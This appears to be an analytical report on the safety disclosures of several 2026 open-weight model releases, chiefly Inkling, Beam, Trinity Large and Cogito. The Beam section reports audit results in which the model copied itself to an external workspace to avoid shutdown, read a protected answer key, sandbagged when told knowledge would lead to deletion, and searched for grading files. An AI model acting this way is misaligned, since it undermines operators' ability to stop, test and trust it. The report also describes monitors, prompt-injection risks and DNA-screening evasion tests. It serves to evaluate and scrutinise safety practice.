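The difference is close to zero if attackers can already get a model that is at least as useful for every dangerous task. The argument holds only if Inkling is no more capable than existing open models at dangerous tasks and does not make those tasks easier in some other way, such as by being cheaper to run or easier to modify.

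The best defence of this reasoning is that it measures only what the release decision can change. Thinking Machines Lab cannot recall the models that other companies have published, so attackers would still have had those models if it had kept Inkling private. Researchers and businesses would have gone without a useful one. A company that judged Inkling by its total potential for harm could withhold it without making anyone safer.

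Withholding a model can even increase risk if people who would have used it choose one with weaker safeguards. A business that needs an open model and can't get Inkling might pick DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused far fewer harmful requests on FORTRESS. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) describes a July 24 letter in which 235 companies, led by Microsoft, argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. Their point about the risks of closed models is fair, though many of the companies have a commercial interest in open models, and the point supports openness in general more than the release of any particular model.

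Inkling's ordinary benchmark scores also make the company's claim plausible. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks, Inkling scored 63.8% and the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7% and GLM 5.2 scored 40.1%. A model this far behind GLM 5.2 in general ability is unlikely to be much better at hacking.

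This inference is weaker for biological weapons because, as the company suggests in its July 31 post, dangerous biological knowledge may depend on particular documents in the training data, such as laboratory protocols, and not just on general intelligence. If so, developers could remove those documents and keep the model's other abilities, which the company considers a promising research direction. But a model with mediocre general scores could also have unusually extensive knowledge of a dangerous subject if its training data happened to cover it, and only a test of that subject would show this.

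### Objections to the argument

**Each release raises the baseline.** Once Inkling is public, it joins the set S, and the next developer can point to it as an existing model. A release that would have added a lot of risk in 2024 may add very little in 2026, because other companies have released strong models since then. The least careful developers then set the standard for everyone else. Two companies with equally dangerous models could each refuse to release first, but once one does, the other can say that its own model adds no risk.

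It is reasonable to judge a single release against the current baseline, since a developer should respond to the world as it is. But to notice when the whole baseline has become dangerous, a company also needs a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology. Thinking Machines Lab has published no such limit.

Small increases in risk add up over a series of releases. Suppose that developers treat any increase of less than 2 points on some danger scale as immaterial. Ten releases that each add 1.5 points would all pass, but together they would raise the level by 15 points. An increase that is "not material" can still be above zero, and no test can show that it is exactly zero. A small or noisy test makes the problem worse because it can easily miss a modest increase.

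**A new combination of skills can matter even if no single skill is new.** Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) calls Inkling the first open model of its size that natively accepts text, images and audio and can process a million tokens at once. Someone could, for example, show it photographs of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. One existing model might know as much chemistry and another might be as good with images, but an attacker may benefit from having both skills in one model. Comparing models one test at a time can miss that benefit.

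Inkling's full version needs about two terabytes of graphics memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Hugging Face reports that a heavily compressed version needs 95% less but loses some accuracy. Outsiders often produce such versions soon after a release, so a developer has to consider how accessible the model will become as well as how accessible it is at release.

The company acknowledges this issue in its July 31 post, writing that a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, ease of customization or accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use. This is a better standard than capability scores alone. But on access, the company mainly argues that models of comparable or greater strength are already available, which is again an argument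 about capability. It reports no separate results for dangerous tasks involving images and audio, or for compressed versions of the model.

**Readers cannot check the comparison.** A claim about marginal risk concerns the difference between two numbers, and the company has published neither. This is the most serious objection to Inkling's release documents because it is the easiest to fix. A table with scores for Inkling, its helpful-only variant and a few named open models would let outsiders judge whether the difference was small and add up the increases over several releases. The problems of baselines and accumulation would remain even with perfect disclosure, and no single company can solve them.

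### Staged release and Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines Lab relies on marginal risk for now, but it expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier. It suggests releasing stronger models in stages. Selected users such as security teams would get access first, to find and fix weaknesses. The public would then use the model on servers that the company monitors, and the company would release the weights only if the evidence supported doing so. A hosted fine-tuning service, such as the company's Tinker, provides a middle stage in which customers can adapt a model without downloading it and the company can still revoke access.

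*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach to releasing models. It argues that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when the conditions for safe release are unclear. Releasing a model in stages helps clarify those conditions only if the company specifies what would stop the model from moving to the next stage. In July, Thinking Machines Lab listed what would stop a model from advancing among its open questions, along with how to measure whether society's defences are ready.

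Thinking Machines first applied the approach to its next model. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company launched the model on November 5 through Tinker alone and intended to release the weights the following week, after external safety testing and red-teaming. Keeping the weights closed until those tests were complete gave the company a chance to act on a bad result. But a week is little time to observe how people misuse a model, and the company announced the planned release before it had all the test results.

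Inkling 2 Small also shows how fast the baseline can rise. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) scored it 31 on the firm's index of general ability, 18 points higher than Inkling-Small, released just over three months earlier. On a test of automation tasks, the score rose from 5% to 46%. The firm calculated that it would be the highest-scoring open model from outside China once its weights were public. Yet in Thinking Machines Lab's own coding comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat it on most of the tests. The company could therefore make the same argument again for a much stronger model.

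As of December 5, 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the company released those weights on schedule or has published the more detailed framework it promised in July. In its November announcement, the company still referred readers to the July post for its approach, which suggests that it had not yet replaced that post.

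## What did Reflection AI disclose about Beam?

Reflection AI released Beam's weights on October 16, 2026, and published a technical report in November. The safety chapter of *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fills about 40 pages, roughly 30% of the main text. It gives scores for Beam and other open models on tests of dangerous capabilities. The other models include Inkling, so the report supplies some of the scores that Thinking Machines Lab did not publish for that model.

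### From preview to technical report

Constantin reported that Reflection previewed Beam on October 5, while final red-teaming was still under way. The next day, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* that the weights would arrive later that month. Reflection had therefore announced an approximate release date before it finished testing. It could still have postponed the release after a bad result, but a public promise makes that more embarrassing and expensive.

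As of December 5, 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Reflection's launch posts or Beam's model card on Hugging Face contained any safety results. Reflection published its technical report at least sixteen days after the weights, so early users of Beam did not have it. The delay was at least as long as the one before Thinking Machines Lab's post on Inkling. Reflection describes the outside evaluations in its report as "predeployment", so the company may have had the results when it decided to release Beam.

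The table applies the eight-item checklist for open-weight releases to Beam.

| Item | Beam |
|---|---|
| Risk areas named | Yes, four |
| Numerical results | Yes |
| Test methods | Yes, in detail |
| Testing with refusals removed | Unconfirmed |
| Outside testers named | Yes, including Gray Swan and Irregular |
| Release threshold | Ratings defined, but the rating that would block a release is unconfirmed |
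| Standing framework | Yes, full text unconfirmed |
| Published no later than the weights | Technical report no, model card unconfirmed |

### What a "Limited" rating means

Reflection's standing policy, the Open Safety Framework, covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" in all four areas. A Limited model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially add to the threats that comparable open models already pose.

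The framework also has a "Critical" rating. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it contributes decisively to a disastrous attack on critical infrastructure, or to a broad advantage for attackers, that would have been impossible with existing models. Existing models include released open models and frontier models without robust safeguards, so a poorly protected closed model can also raise the baseline for comparison.

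Both ratings rest on marginal risk, as did Thinking Machines Lab's argument for Inkling. Reflection's version is much easier to check because the company names the other models and publishes their scores. But the baseline can still rise with each release. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, for example, all thirteen models scored at least 48.3%, compared with a human expert reference of 31%. A rating that compares models only with each other can't show that they all outscored the experts. Reflection points out, though, that answering questions better than experts doesn't mean a model can help someone make a weapon.

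Reflection also considers "broader societal factors", such as the practical barriers to misuse. These matter because knowing how to grow a virus is of little use without a laboratory. But Reflection doesn't explain how much weight it gives them, so readers can't work out from the scores alone what rating a stronger model would get.

### How Reflection trained Beam's refusals

Reflection reports that it filtered Beam's training data to remove duplicates, sexual content, sensitive personal information and operational material on cyberattacks, such as malware source code. It plans "tailored" filtering for individual harms in future models. In describing Beam's filtering, Reflection does not mention removing dangerous biology material, the measure that Thinking Machines Lab considers promising.

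Reflection then trained a separate copy of the model as a safety teacher. A model given the company's safety policy wrote sample answers with its reasoning, and a second model rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection trained the teacher on these examples without giving it the policy. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's training data at this stage. Reflection then used reinforcement learning to train the teacher on harmful and harmless requests, with a judge model rewarding it for handling each correctly. Finally, Beam learned from this teacher and another trained for coding and other tasks.

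The company reports how the last two training stages changed the model's behavior, which developers rarely have to publish. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Combining the two teachers then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. This last stage was meant mainly to merge skills, but it undid about half of the gain in refusals, which suggests that customers' own training could change Beam's refusals too.

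### The Iris refusal score

Reflection's main safety score comes from its own test suite, Iris Safety Evaluations. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, these results put Beam on the observed "Pareto frontier", meaning no model in the comparison did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

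The suite covers 15 kinds of harm, including weapons, fraud and self-harm. People wrote the conversations for its non-agentic tests. The requests in them range from clearly harmless, to sensitive but permissible, to harmful with an innocent framing, to openly harmful. This design is more demanding than StrongREJECT's. The suite can also add instructions from a malicious developer trying to make the model break the rules.

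Beam may do better on these prompts than on others of the same kind, because Reflection used the suite throughout training to find out when safety got better or worse, and the judge that rewarded Beam during reinforcement learning worked similarly to the one in the test. The score also averages all the categories, even though failing to refuse a request about nerve agents is much worse than failing to refuse one about a minor fraud.

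Reflection promised to release the suite within weeks, which would let outsiders repeat the test and add other models. It is unconfirmed whether the company had released it by December 5, 2026.

### Biological knowledge and skills

For biology, Reflection relied largely on tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. It ran every automated benchmark three times on each model. On the molecular biology, virology and pathogen tests, a model had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get any credit for a question.

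| Test | Human expert reference | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 models | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (200 questions) | 33% | 48.5% | 8 | 59.3% |
| Advanced biology problems (96 questions) | 14% | 37.9% | 8 | 47.9% |
| Virology (107 questions) | 21.1% | 52% | 3 (tied) | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens (100 questions) | 31% | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| Designing DNA fragments (10 targets) | Not given | 82.1% | 11 | 100% |
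| Evading DNA order screening (10 sequences) | Not given | 27.9% | 11 | 46.2% |

Beam ranks highest on the two tests closest to biological weapons knowledge. Its lead on the human pathogen test means little by itself, because GLM-5.2 was close behind at 60.7% and the test has only 100 questions. The results support Reflection's claim that Beam is within the range of existing models, though it is at the top of that range on this subject. Beam ranked only eighth in molecular biology, which suggests that general scores are a poor guide to dangerous knowledge.

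The last two tests in the table measure whether a model can carry out a task on a computer. In one, the model divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and join together. In the other, it tries to disguise dangerous sequences from the screening software that DNA suppliers use. Nobody ordered any DNA, so the scores do not show that the plans would work.

Beam looks much more capable when it gets several attempts. It solved each of the ten fragment targets at least once in three attempts. Its average on the screening task was low, but counting only its best attempt for each sequence raised its score to 51.6% and its rank from eleventh to fifth. An attacker gains little from extra attempts unless they can check the results and keep the best. Meta used the same reasoning to score Code World Model's hacking attempts.

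Three of the compared models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, also served as the jury for the advanced biology problems and the screening task, so they graded their own answers along with Beam's. Outside graders would have removed this possible source of bias, which did not affect the three multiple-choice tests because they needed no jury.

The same tests give a first look at Inkling's biological capabilities. Inkling scored 55.5% in virology, second to GLM-5.2, and both models scored 100% on the fragment task. These results are consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's claim that Inkling added little to what open models could already do.

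### Biological refusals

Reflection used SecureBio's BioTIER, which has 398 high-risk prompts and 144 harmless ones, to test whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts. Only Meta's Muse Glimmer refused more, at 77.1%, while gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% and every other model, including Inkling, refused 35.9% or fewer. Beam still answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts.

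Beam's result is good for an open model but leaves a lot of room for misuse. Beam failed to refuse more than a third of the prompts about catastrophic harm. It refused none of the attempts at the screening task, even though the goal was to get dangerous DNA past a safety check. One possible explanation is that models learn to recognize dangerous questions in conversation more easily than dangerous jobs made up of many small technical steps.

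Refusals may also have lowered Beam's capability scores slightly. On the advanced biology problems, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.8% when Reflection excluded those refusals. On the three multiple-choice tests, Reflection scored refusals as wrong answers and did not count them separately.

Leaving out refusals is a partial substitute for testing a helpful-only variant. It corrects for open refusals but misses answers in which a model holds back without refusing. It also cannot show what Beam could do after an attacker trained it on dangerous material. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for this by doing such training itself. It is unconfirmed whether Reflection tested a helpful-only version of Beam or one trained on dangerous material.

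### A bioweapon planning trial with 20 people

In addition to automated tests, Reflection asked 20 people without a scientific education to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. They had five hours and could use only the AI model assigned to them. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. An expert then marked the plans with a scoring guide of 14 weighted indicators, which Nemesys Insights developed with specialists in influenza research.

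Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices.

Ten people per model are too few to support that conclusion. If none of ten participants succeeds at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, for example with an ordinary search engine, so it can suggest which of two models helps more but cannot measure how much either adds to a person's abilities.

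Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 because it wanted to measure Beam's marginal risk, which makes a group without AI less important. But Beam may have scored lower partly because it refused more requests, since its refusal rate on BioTIER was much higher than Kimi K3's. A trial with a helpful-only variant would have separated the effect of refusals from that of lower capability. Reflection is also in the early stages of trials in real laboratories, which it intends to use for more capable models.

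### Chemical weapons

The *Beam Model Technical Report* provides much less evidence on chemistry. Its chemical weapons part reports results from one test, WMDP-Chem, which has 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical threats. Beam scored 62.4%, in the lower part of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%. Random guessing would score 25%.

Reflection measured the probability Beam assigned to each of the four answer letters and took the most likely one as Beam's answer. The model did not have to write a response, so refusals should hardly affect this result, and the test is a fairly direct measure of the model's knowledge.

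It does not show whether Beam could guide someone through a synthesis or solve problems along the way. Reflection also cites an outside evaluation to support its Limited rating. Several open models scored about 15 points higher, so the claim that Beam adds little chemical knowledge is plausible. But the company has far less public evidence about practical help in chemistry than in biology.

### Loss of control

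Reflection assesses loss of control by asking whether people can see what a model has done, trust the tests they ran on it, and intervene in its behavior. It gave Beam a rating of "Limited" because it found no material loss of any of these abilities. Some of the detailed results are more concerning than the rating suggests.

To test the first property, Reflection checked whether another model, the monitor, could detect certain kinds of bad behavior by reading Beam's output. It compared Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese open model of similar size. When a prompt claimed that an authority figure had endorsed an answer, the monitor was much better at detecting deference to that claim in Beam, with a score of about 0.90, than in GLM-5.3-Flash, with a score of 0.5 to 0.6. Scores were low for both models when the monitor had to detect that a model had changed an ethical judgement to agree with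 the user.

Another test looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately answering badly to hide an ability. The models received prompts stating that having advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion. The monitor detected Beam's sandbagging with high accuracy. Reflection reported scores only where the prompts reliably changed behavior on at least 10% of questions. GLM-5.3-Flash has no score because it rarely sandbagged, but Beam must have met that threshold, since it has a score.

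For the second property, Reflection counted how often Beam said it was in a test. In tests other than the jailbreak tests, where prompts try to trick a model into breaking its rules, Beam said this about as often as it did in ordinary conversations, and significantly less often than Inkling did. Reflection notes that a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

Reflection tested the third property with automated audits. An auditor model simulated a workplace in 16 scenarios, each giving the tested model a job and an unrelated opportunity to weaken a control over itself. Reflection ran each scenario 20 times, discarded invalid runs, and counted how often the model attempted or carried out a clear violation.

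Beam never resisted a shutdown or undermined oversight. It had a violation rate of 0.1 for tampering with evaluations, because it read a protected answer key after it had worked out the answers. Its rate was 0.3 for unauthorized persistence, such as copying itself or continuing to run after an authorized stop. All of the persistence violations came from one scenario, in which Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish its job. It began copying itself to an external workspace, without telling anyone, so that the copy could complete the work.

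The average makes Beam's attempts to copy itself seem less frequent than they were. The three persistence scenarios had 20 runs each, so a rate of 0.3 corresponds to about 18 of 60 runs. If all 18 came from one scenario, Beam tried to copy itself in about nine out of ten of that scenario's runs. The exact figure depends on rounding and on how many runs Reflection discarded, but the behavior was typical of Beam in this situation.

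Reflection calls the violations "task-driven rather than self-preserving" because Beam's written reasoning was about finishing the job. That may be true, but Beam usually acknowledged beforehand that the copying was not allowed. An operator who wants to shut down an agent has a problem whatever the agent's reason for continuing. In Reflection's favor, the audits tested whether models were willing to commit violations, not whether they could defeat real security controls. Some of the other models also avoided violations only because they did not notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

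The biology tests showed a related warning sign. During the fragment task, Beam and Inkling searched their computer environment for information about the grading more than the other models did. Beam looked for file names suggesting tests or expected answers. It found nothing useful, so the scores are still valid, but the search took place in a capability test that Reflection had not designed to provoke such behavior.

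Reflection is extending this work outside simulations. It and Andon Labs, which tests how AI models behave when they run businesses, have put Beam in charge of a vending business in Reflection's New York office. Beam chooses the stock, prices and suppliers, while people approve bank transfers and enforce spending limits. The study was still running when Reflection published the report, so its final results could not have informed the release decision.

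### Cyberattacks

Reflection tested Beam's hacking skills on 50 challenges from Irregular, a security evaluation company. In each one, Beam could run up to 1,000 commands to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system or analysing a program. The challenges are not public, so Beam could not have memorized the solutions.

Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the only expert one. On the 14 hard challenges, it had the second-highest result. The two strongest models solved 31 of the 50 challenges. According to Reflection, Beam outperformed all Western open models but not the leading open models overall. This supports a Limited rating if the baseline includes Chinese models.

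But while most models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, Beam failed five of them and did unusually well on the hard ones. The cause is unlikely to be a lack of skill and may be Mirror, the software that Reflection used to let Beam issue commands and read the results. Reflection had not tuned Mirror for cybersecurity and acknowledges that better software could raise Beam's scores "materially".

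The company argues that this would not change its overall assessment, because Beam's success rate falls so steeply on the hardest challenges. That is reasonable for fully automated attacks, but less reassuring for a skilled hacker who uses Beam as an assistant and can help when it gets stuck. Anyone can also build better software around the downloaded weights, so the published score is closer to a minimum than to the worst case.

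### Laser and restricted access

Reflection offers Laser, its penetration-testing capability, only to vetted security teams. Penetration testing means breaking into a system, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The same skills are useful for real attacks, so it makes sense to vet users.

The restriction's effect depends on how Laser works, which is unconfirmed as of December 5, 2026. If Laser is a separately trained model whose weights Reflection keeps private, the company can refuse customers and withdraw access. If it is a set of tools and instructions around the public version of Beam, Reflection controls only those additions, and a capable outsider could develop similar ones. The restriction would then give defenders only a head start.

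In the second case, Beam's cyber rating should also account for its performance with Laser, which would better indicate what attackers could eventually achieve. It is unconfirmed whether Reflection has run its 50 challenges with Laser. Releasing a model while restricting a tool built on it is consistent only if the tool adds something that outsiders would struggle to reproduce.

### Tools for checking a customized model

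According to Deutscher, Reflection's tools for measuring the effects of customization came with training recipes, which are code templates for fine-tuning Beam. The exact tests are unconfirmed, but the basic method is to run the same prompts on the original and customized models and compare the results.

Suppose a bank fine-tunes Beam on its customer service records. Training on thousands of helpful replies might make the model more likely to comply with any request, including harmful ones. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning would reveal a large change, and the bank could then add safety examples to its training data or put a filter in front of the model. Such tests are useful in practice, and few customers would have the expertise to build them.

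Small changes are harder to detect. On a test of 200 harmful prompts, a drop in the refusal rate from 89% to 84% could easily be due to chance. The tools can also miss problems that their prompts do not cover, such as a customized model complying in another language with requests it still refuses in English.

The tools do not protect against someone who wants to remove the model's refusals. Such a user can skip the tests or use them to confirm that the removal worked. The tools are best understood as quality control for honest customers, and the recipes released with them make every kind of fine-tuning easier.

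### The internal gate

Reflection has advertised for a safety lead to act as a gatekeeper for its open-weight releases. The published evidence matches much of what the advert describes. Gray Swan tested Beam's resistance to adversarial attacks and hidden instructions, Irregular ran an independent cyber evaluation, and other outsiders took part in red-teaming.

There is less public evidence that the gate could have stopped Beam's release. It is unconfirmed who made the final decision, whether the safety lead could overrule executives, and whether any result led Reflection to change the model or consider delaying it. OpenAI, by comparison, said its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for gpt-oss.

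The Open Safety Framework lists unauthorized persistence and self-replication among the behaviors that can make a model Critical if they put it beyond its operators' control. Beam tried to copy itself, but Reflection had reasons for deciding that Beam was far from that point. Reflection did not say how frequent or successful such attempts would have to be to change the rating, which would have been useful to know.

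## What do Arcee and Deep Cogito say about safety in their release documents?

Arcee AI and Deep Cogito published far less about safety than Thinking Machines Lab or Reflection. Arcee's technical report on Trinity Large contains no safety tests, and Arcee mentions safety in its model cards only to warn that two raw versions of the model have had no safety training. Deep Cogito calls its training method an "alignment strategy" but reports only capability scores. It also retrains models from other developers, whose safety findings may not apply to the retrained versions.

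### The Trinity Large technical report

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arcee built the model with Prime Intellect, which managed the computing clusters, and DatologyAI, which curated the data. The report gives extensive engineering detail, including equations for each part of the architecture, learning rates for all three sizes of Trinity, and how the model splits long numbers into groups of three digits.

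The team also reports problems it had during training. In early runs, the model spread its work more and more unevenly among the 256 "experts" in its mixture-of-experts design, until some collapsed and learning stalled. The team had little time, so it made six changes at once, and it acknowledges that it cannot tell which ones helped. It also discloses that a bug in the training code had switched off one planned protection against instability.

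The report gives no refusal rates or dangerous-capability results and does not discuss red-teaming or misuse. Its evaluation chapter covers mathematics, code, common sense, knowledge, reasoning and speed.

Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, increasing the share of code, mathematics and science as training went on. For this dataset, DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by selecting good documents and rewriting them in other forms, such as questions and answers. In the section on data, Sirovatka and colleagues explain that the rewriting made information denser and more accessible, but they don't mention removing dangerous material first. If the selected documents included a hazardous laboratory protocol, the same process could have produced several clearer versions of it. DatologyAI may well have filtered out such documents, but readers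 can't tell whether it did.

The report is just as unclear about the later training stages. Arcee filtered its instruction examples for "quality, formatting, and length". In a short stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model graded replies to prompts that had no clear right answer. Either step could have taught the model to decline some harmful requests, but the report doesn't say whether either did.

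Sirovatka and colleagues write that organizations want models they can audit and run themselves, with clear information about where the data came from. Safety results would also be useful to those organizations.

### Warnings on the raw versions only

Arcee published four versions of Trinity Large, each with its own card.

| Version | Training | Safety or limitations text in the card |
|---|---|---|
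| TrueBase | First 10 trillion tokens only | Warning that the model is not aligned for safety |
| Base | All 17 trillion tokens, no chat training | Same warning |
| Preview | Base plus light instruction training | None |
| Thinking | Base plus training in reasoning and agentic tasks | None |

Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* card has the clearest safety statement in any of these documents. Arcee warns that the model is "Not aligned for safety, helpfulness, or conversational tone" and may behave in raw or unstable ways. This is accurate and useful, because a developer who reads it will know not to put Base directly into a product.

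But Arcee seems to have copied the text from one card to another without checking it. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* card lists the same four limitations, including that the model had no training on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. That is true of TrueBase but not of Base, whose own card gives a limit of 512,000 tokens after further training. CollectionStudio's *Trinity-Large-Base*, a copy of what appears to be a later edition of the Base card, has a new licence but the same mistake. The error has little to do with safety, but it suggests nobody reviewed the limitations section closely.

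The two versions people are most likely to talk to have no such section. Arcee AI states in the *Trinity-Large-Preview* card that it trained this version on 20 billion tokens of instruction data. That is about 0.1% of the amount used in pretraining. Preview may refuse some harmful requests, but Arcee has not published how often it does.

The card for Thinking is long and consists mostly of instructions for software developers. In it, Arcee AI warns that the model can issue malformed commands if a developer deletes its earlier reasoning, which is a reliability problem. The company recommends the model for agents that sort email, write code and schedule meetings. An agent that reads email will encounter messages from strangers, some of which may contain hidden instructions to leak data or take an unwanted action. Reflection had an outside company test Beam against hidden instructions. Arcee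 reports no such test in its card, although this risk concerns ordinary business users far more than biological weapons do.

The technical report doesn't provide the missing information, because it covers Base and Preview but not Thinking. Thinking scored much higher than Preview on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems (96.3% versus 24.0%), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (76.3% versus 63.3%). Even if Arcee had published dangerous-capability results for Preview, they would not have described Thinking.

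### What base checkpoints need

Base and TrueBase are base checkpoints, copies of a model saved at a point in training when it has learned to continue text but not to answer questions politely or decline requests, so a refusal benchmark would reveal little about them. The most useful safety information a developer can give about such a model is what it knows and can do.

These tests are unusually simple to run on a base checkpoint. Testers don't need to make a helpful-only variant, because the model has no trained refusals to remove. Reflection's multiple-choice test of chemical knowledge would also work on base models, since it needs no written answers. Arcee had already given Base several multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, and could have added questions on hazardous chemistry, biology and hacking with little extra work. Tests of longer tasks would take more work, since Arcee would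 first have to teach the model to follow instructions.

Releasing a base checkpoint probably adds only a little risk when the developer also releases a chat version. An attacker doesn't have to remove refusals from the base model, but removing them from the chat version already takes little effort. A base model is also harder to use, and Arcee AI notes that fine-tuning it takes substantial computing power and expertise.

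Releasing a base model like TrueBase lets researchers study what it learned from pretraining alone. VentureBeat adds that companies in regulated industries can audit the model and align it to their own rules without inheriting the biases and quirks of a finished chat model.

The drawback is that whoever fine-tunes the model has to do all of the safety work. A hospital that builds an assistant on Base, for example, has to add every refusal itself. Arcee lists "domain-specific fine-tuning" among the intended uses but doesn't suggest any safety training data or tests in the model card. In half a page, Arcee could give the hospital a starting point by reporting the model's scores for hazardous knowledge and referring to public refusal tests.

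### What Deep Cogito built on

Deep Cogito built its three 2025 releases on models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. These releases show how using another developer's base model can affect safety information.

| Release | Date | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Starting models | Safety tests in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogito v1 | April 8, 2025 | 3, 8, 14, 32 and 70 | Llama and Qwen | None |
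| Cogito v2 | July 31, 2025 | 70, 109, 405 and 671 | Llama for the three smaller models, DeepSeek for the largest | None |
| Cogito v2.1 | November 19, 2025 | 671 | DeepSeek | None |

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) states that the company started from base checkpoints. The card for the smallest model, *cogito-v1-preview-llama-3B*, likewise names the base version of Llama 3.2 as its starting point, not the chat version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. VentureBeat's description of v1 as a version of Llama 3.2 was incomplete because some of the models came from Qwen.

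The announcement of v2 doesn't identify the starting model for the largest model, although the file name that Willison (2025) listed at the time includes the word "deepseek". Deep Cogito confirmed the connection four months later in a footnote to *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025), which refers to an openly licensed DeepSeek base model "from November 2024".

That date made it unclear which DeepSeek model the company meant. The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek model* suggested R1-Lite, because DeepSeek did not release V3-Base until December. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* (2026) entry names V3-Base, which is more likely because V3-Base also has 671 billion parameters. The difference matters for safety because nobody can look up the original model's tests without knowing which model it was.

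Deep Cogito's main claim in its v2.1 post is that Cogito is the best open-weight model from an American company. The post gives the model's origin only in the footnotes, where a customer who avoids Chinese models could miss it. As of December 5, 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Deep Cogito has released a newer model.

### A training method called alignment

Deep Cogito trains its models with iterated distillation and amplification, a method that repeats two steps. In amplification, the model uses extra computing time, for example by reasoning at length or comparing several attempts, to reach a better answer than it would have given immediately. In distillation, further training teaches the model to produce answers of that quality directly. The next round starts with the improved model.

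For the largest v2 model, Deep Cogito also rewarded good intermediate reasoning, not just a correct final answer. Deep Cogito reports in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) that the model's reasoning chains were 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek's R1 for similar performance. All of these changes concern the model's capabilities and efficiency.

The method began in AI safety research as a proposal for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, which may be why Deep Cogito calls it an "alignment strategy". The company emphasizes that the training signal isn't limited by the overseer's intelligence. But a model more capable than its overseer is also harder to check, and repeatedly training a model on its own conclusions could reinforce bad behavior as easily as good. Deep Cogito has published no test of whether this happens. Its evidence consists of benchmarks in mathematics, science,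 coding and general knowledge.

Deep Cogito comes closest to discussing safety in the v2 post, where it writes that it needs techniques to "reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than humans", but it reports no progress on them. In the same post, it plans to build superintelligence and promises to open-source every model it creates. Taken literally, this promise rules out withholding a model because of a bad test result. The risk is limited for models at the level of Cogito v2.1, which had close competitors among open models when it came out, but it would be much greater for the systems Deep Cogito hopes to build.

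The company's other documents add little about safety. The card for the smallest v1 model consists of capability claims and code samples. Unsloth's *Cogito v2.1* page, which repackages the model and its card, has similar content. The European Open Source AI Index also found that the official v2.1 card contains mainly usage information, and found no list of the data used to retrain the model. It is unconfirmed whether the cards for the v2 models mention safety. The only data filtering that Deep Cogito describes in the v1 post is the removal of benchmark questions, which prevents inflated scores but does not address misuse.

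Deep Cogito writes in its v2.1 post that its models have been through multiple internal and external evaluations. It doesn't name the outside evaluators or publish their results, and the context suggests that the evaluations measured performance.

### Which safety findings survive retraining?

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had already documented the original models, which could be offered as a defense of Deep Cogito's silence. How much of that work carries over depends on what the original developer measured.

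| Finding about the original model | Status after another company retrains it |
|---|---|
| What the pretraining data contained | Still true, but the new data also matters |
| The model has dangerous knowledge | Usually still true |
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Needs a new test |
| The chat version refuses harmful requests | Irrelevant if retraining started from the base version, otherwise needs a new test |
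| Filters and monitoring catch misuse | Irrelevant, because they stay on the original developer's servers |

Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability therefore tends to still apply after retraining, but evidence that it lacks one may not. Suppose a developer finds that its model knows a lot about nerve agents but cannot plan a multi-step synthesis. Retraining the model to reason better, as Deep Cogito specifically does with its models, is unlikely to erase the knowledge and might supply the missing skill.

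A harmless example from the v2 release shows how a new ability can go untested. Deep Cogito built its 109-billion-parameter model from a version of Meta's Llama that could already process images. The company reports that the model learned to reason step by step about images, even though Deep Cogito trained it only on text. Deep Cogito had not planned this and had not run any visual benchmarks. Meta's documents could not have covered this ability either, because it arose only after Deep Cogito's training.

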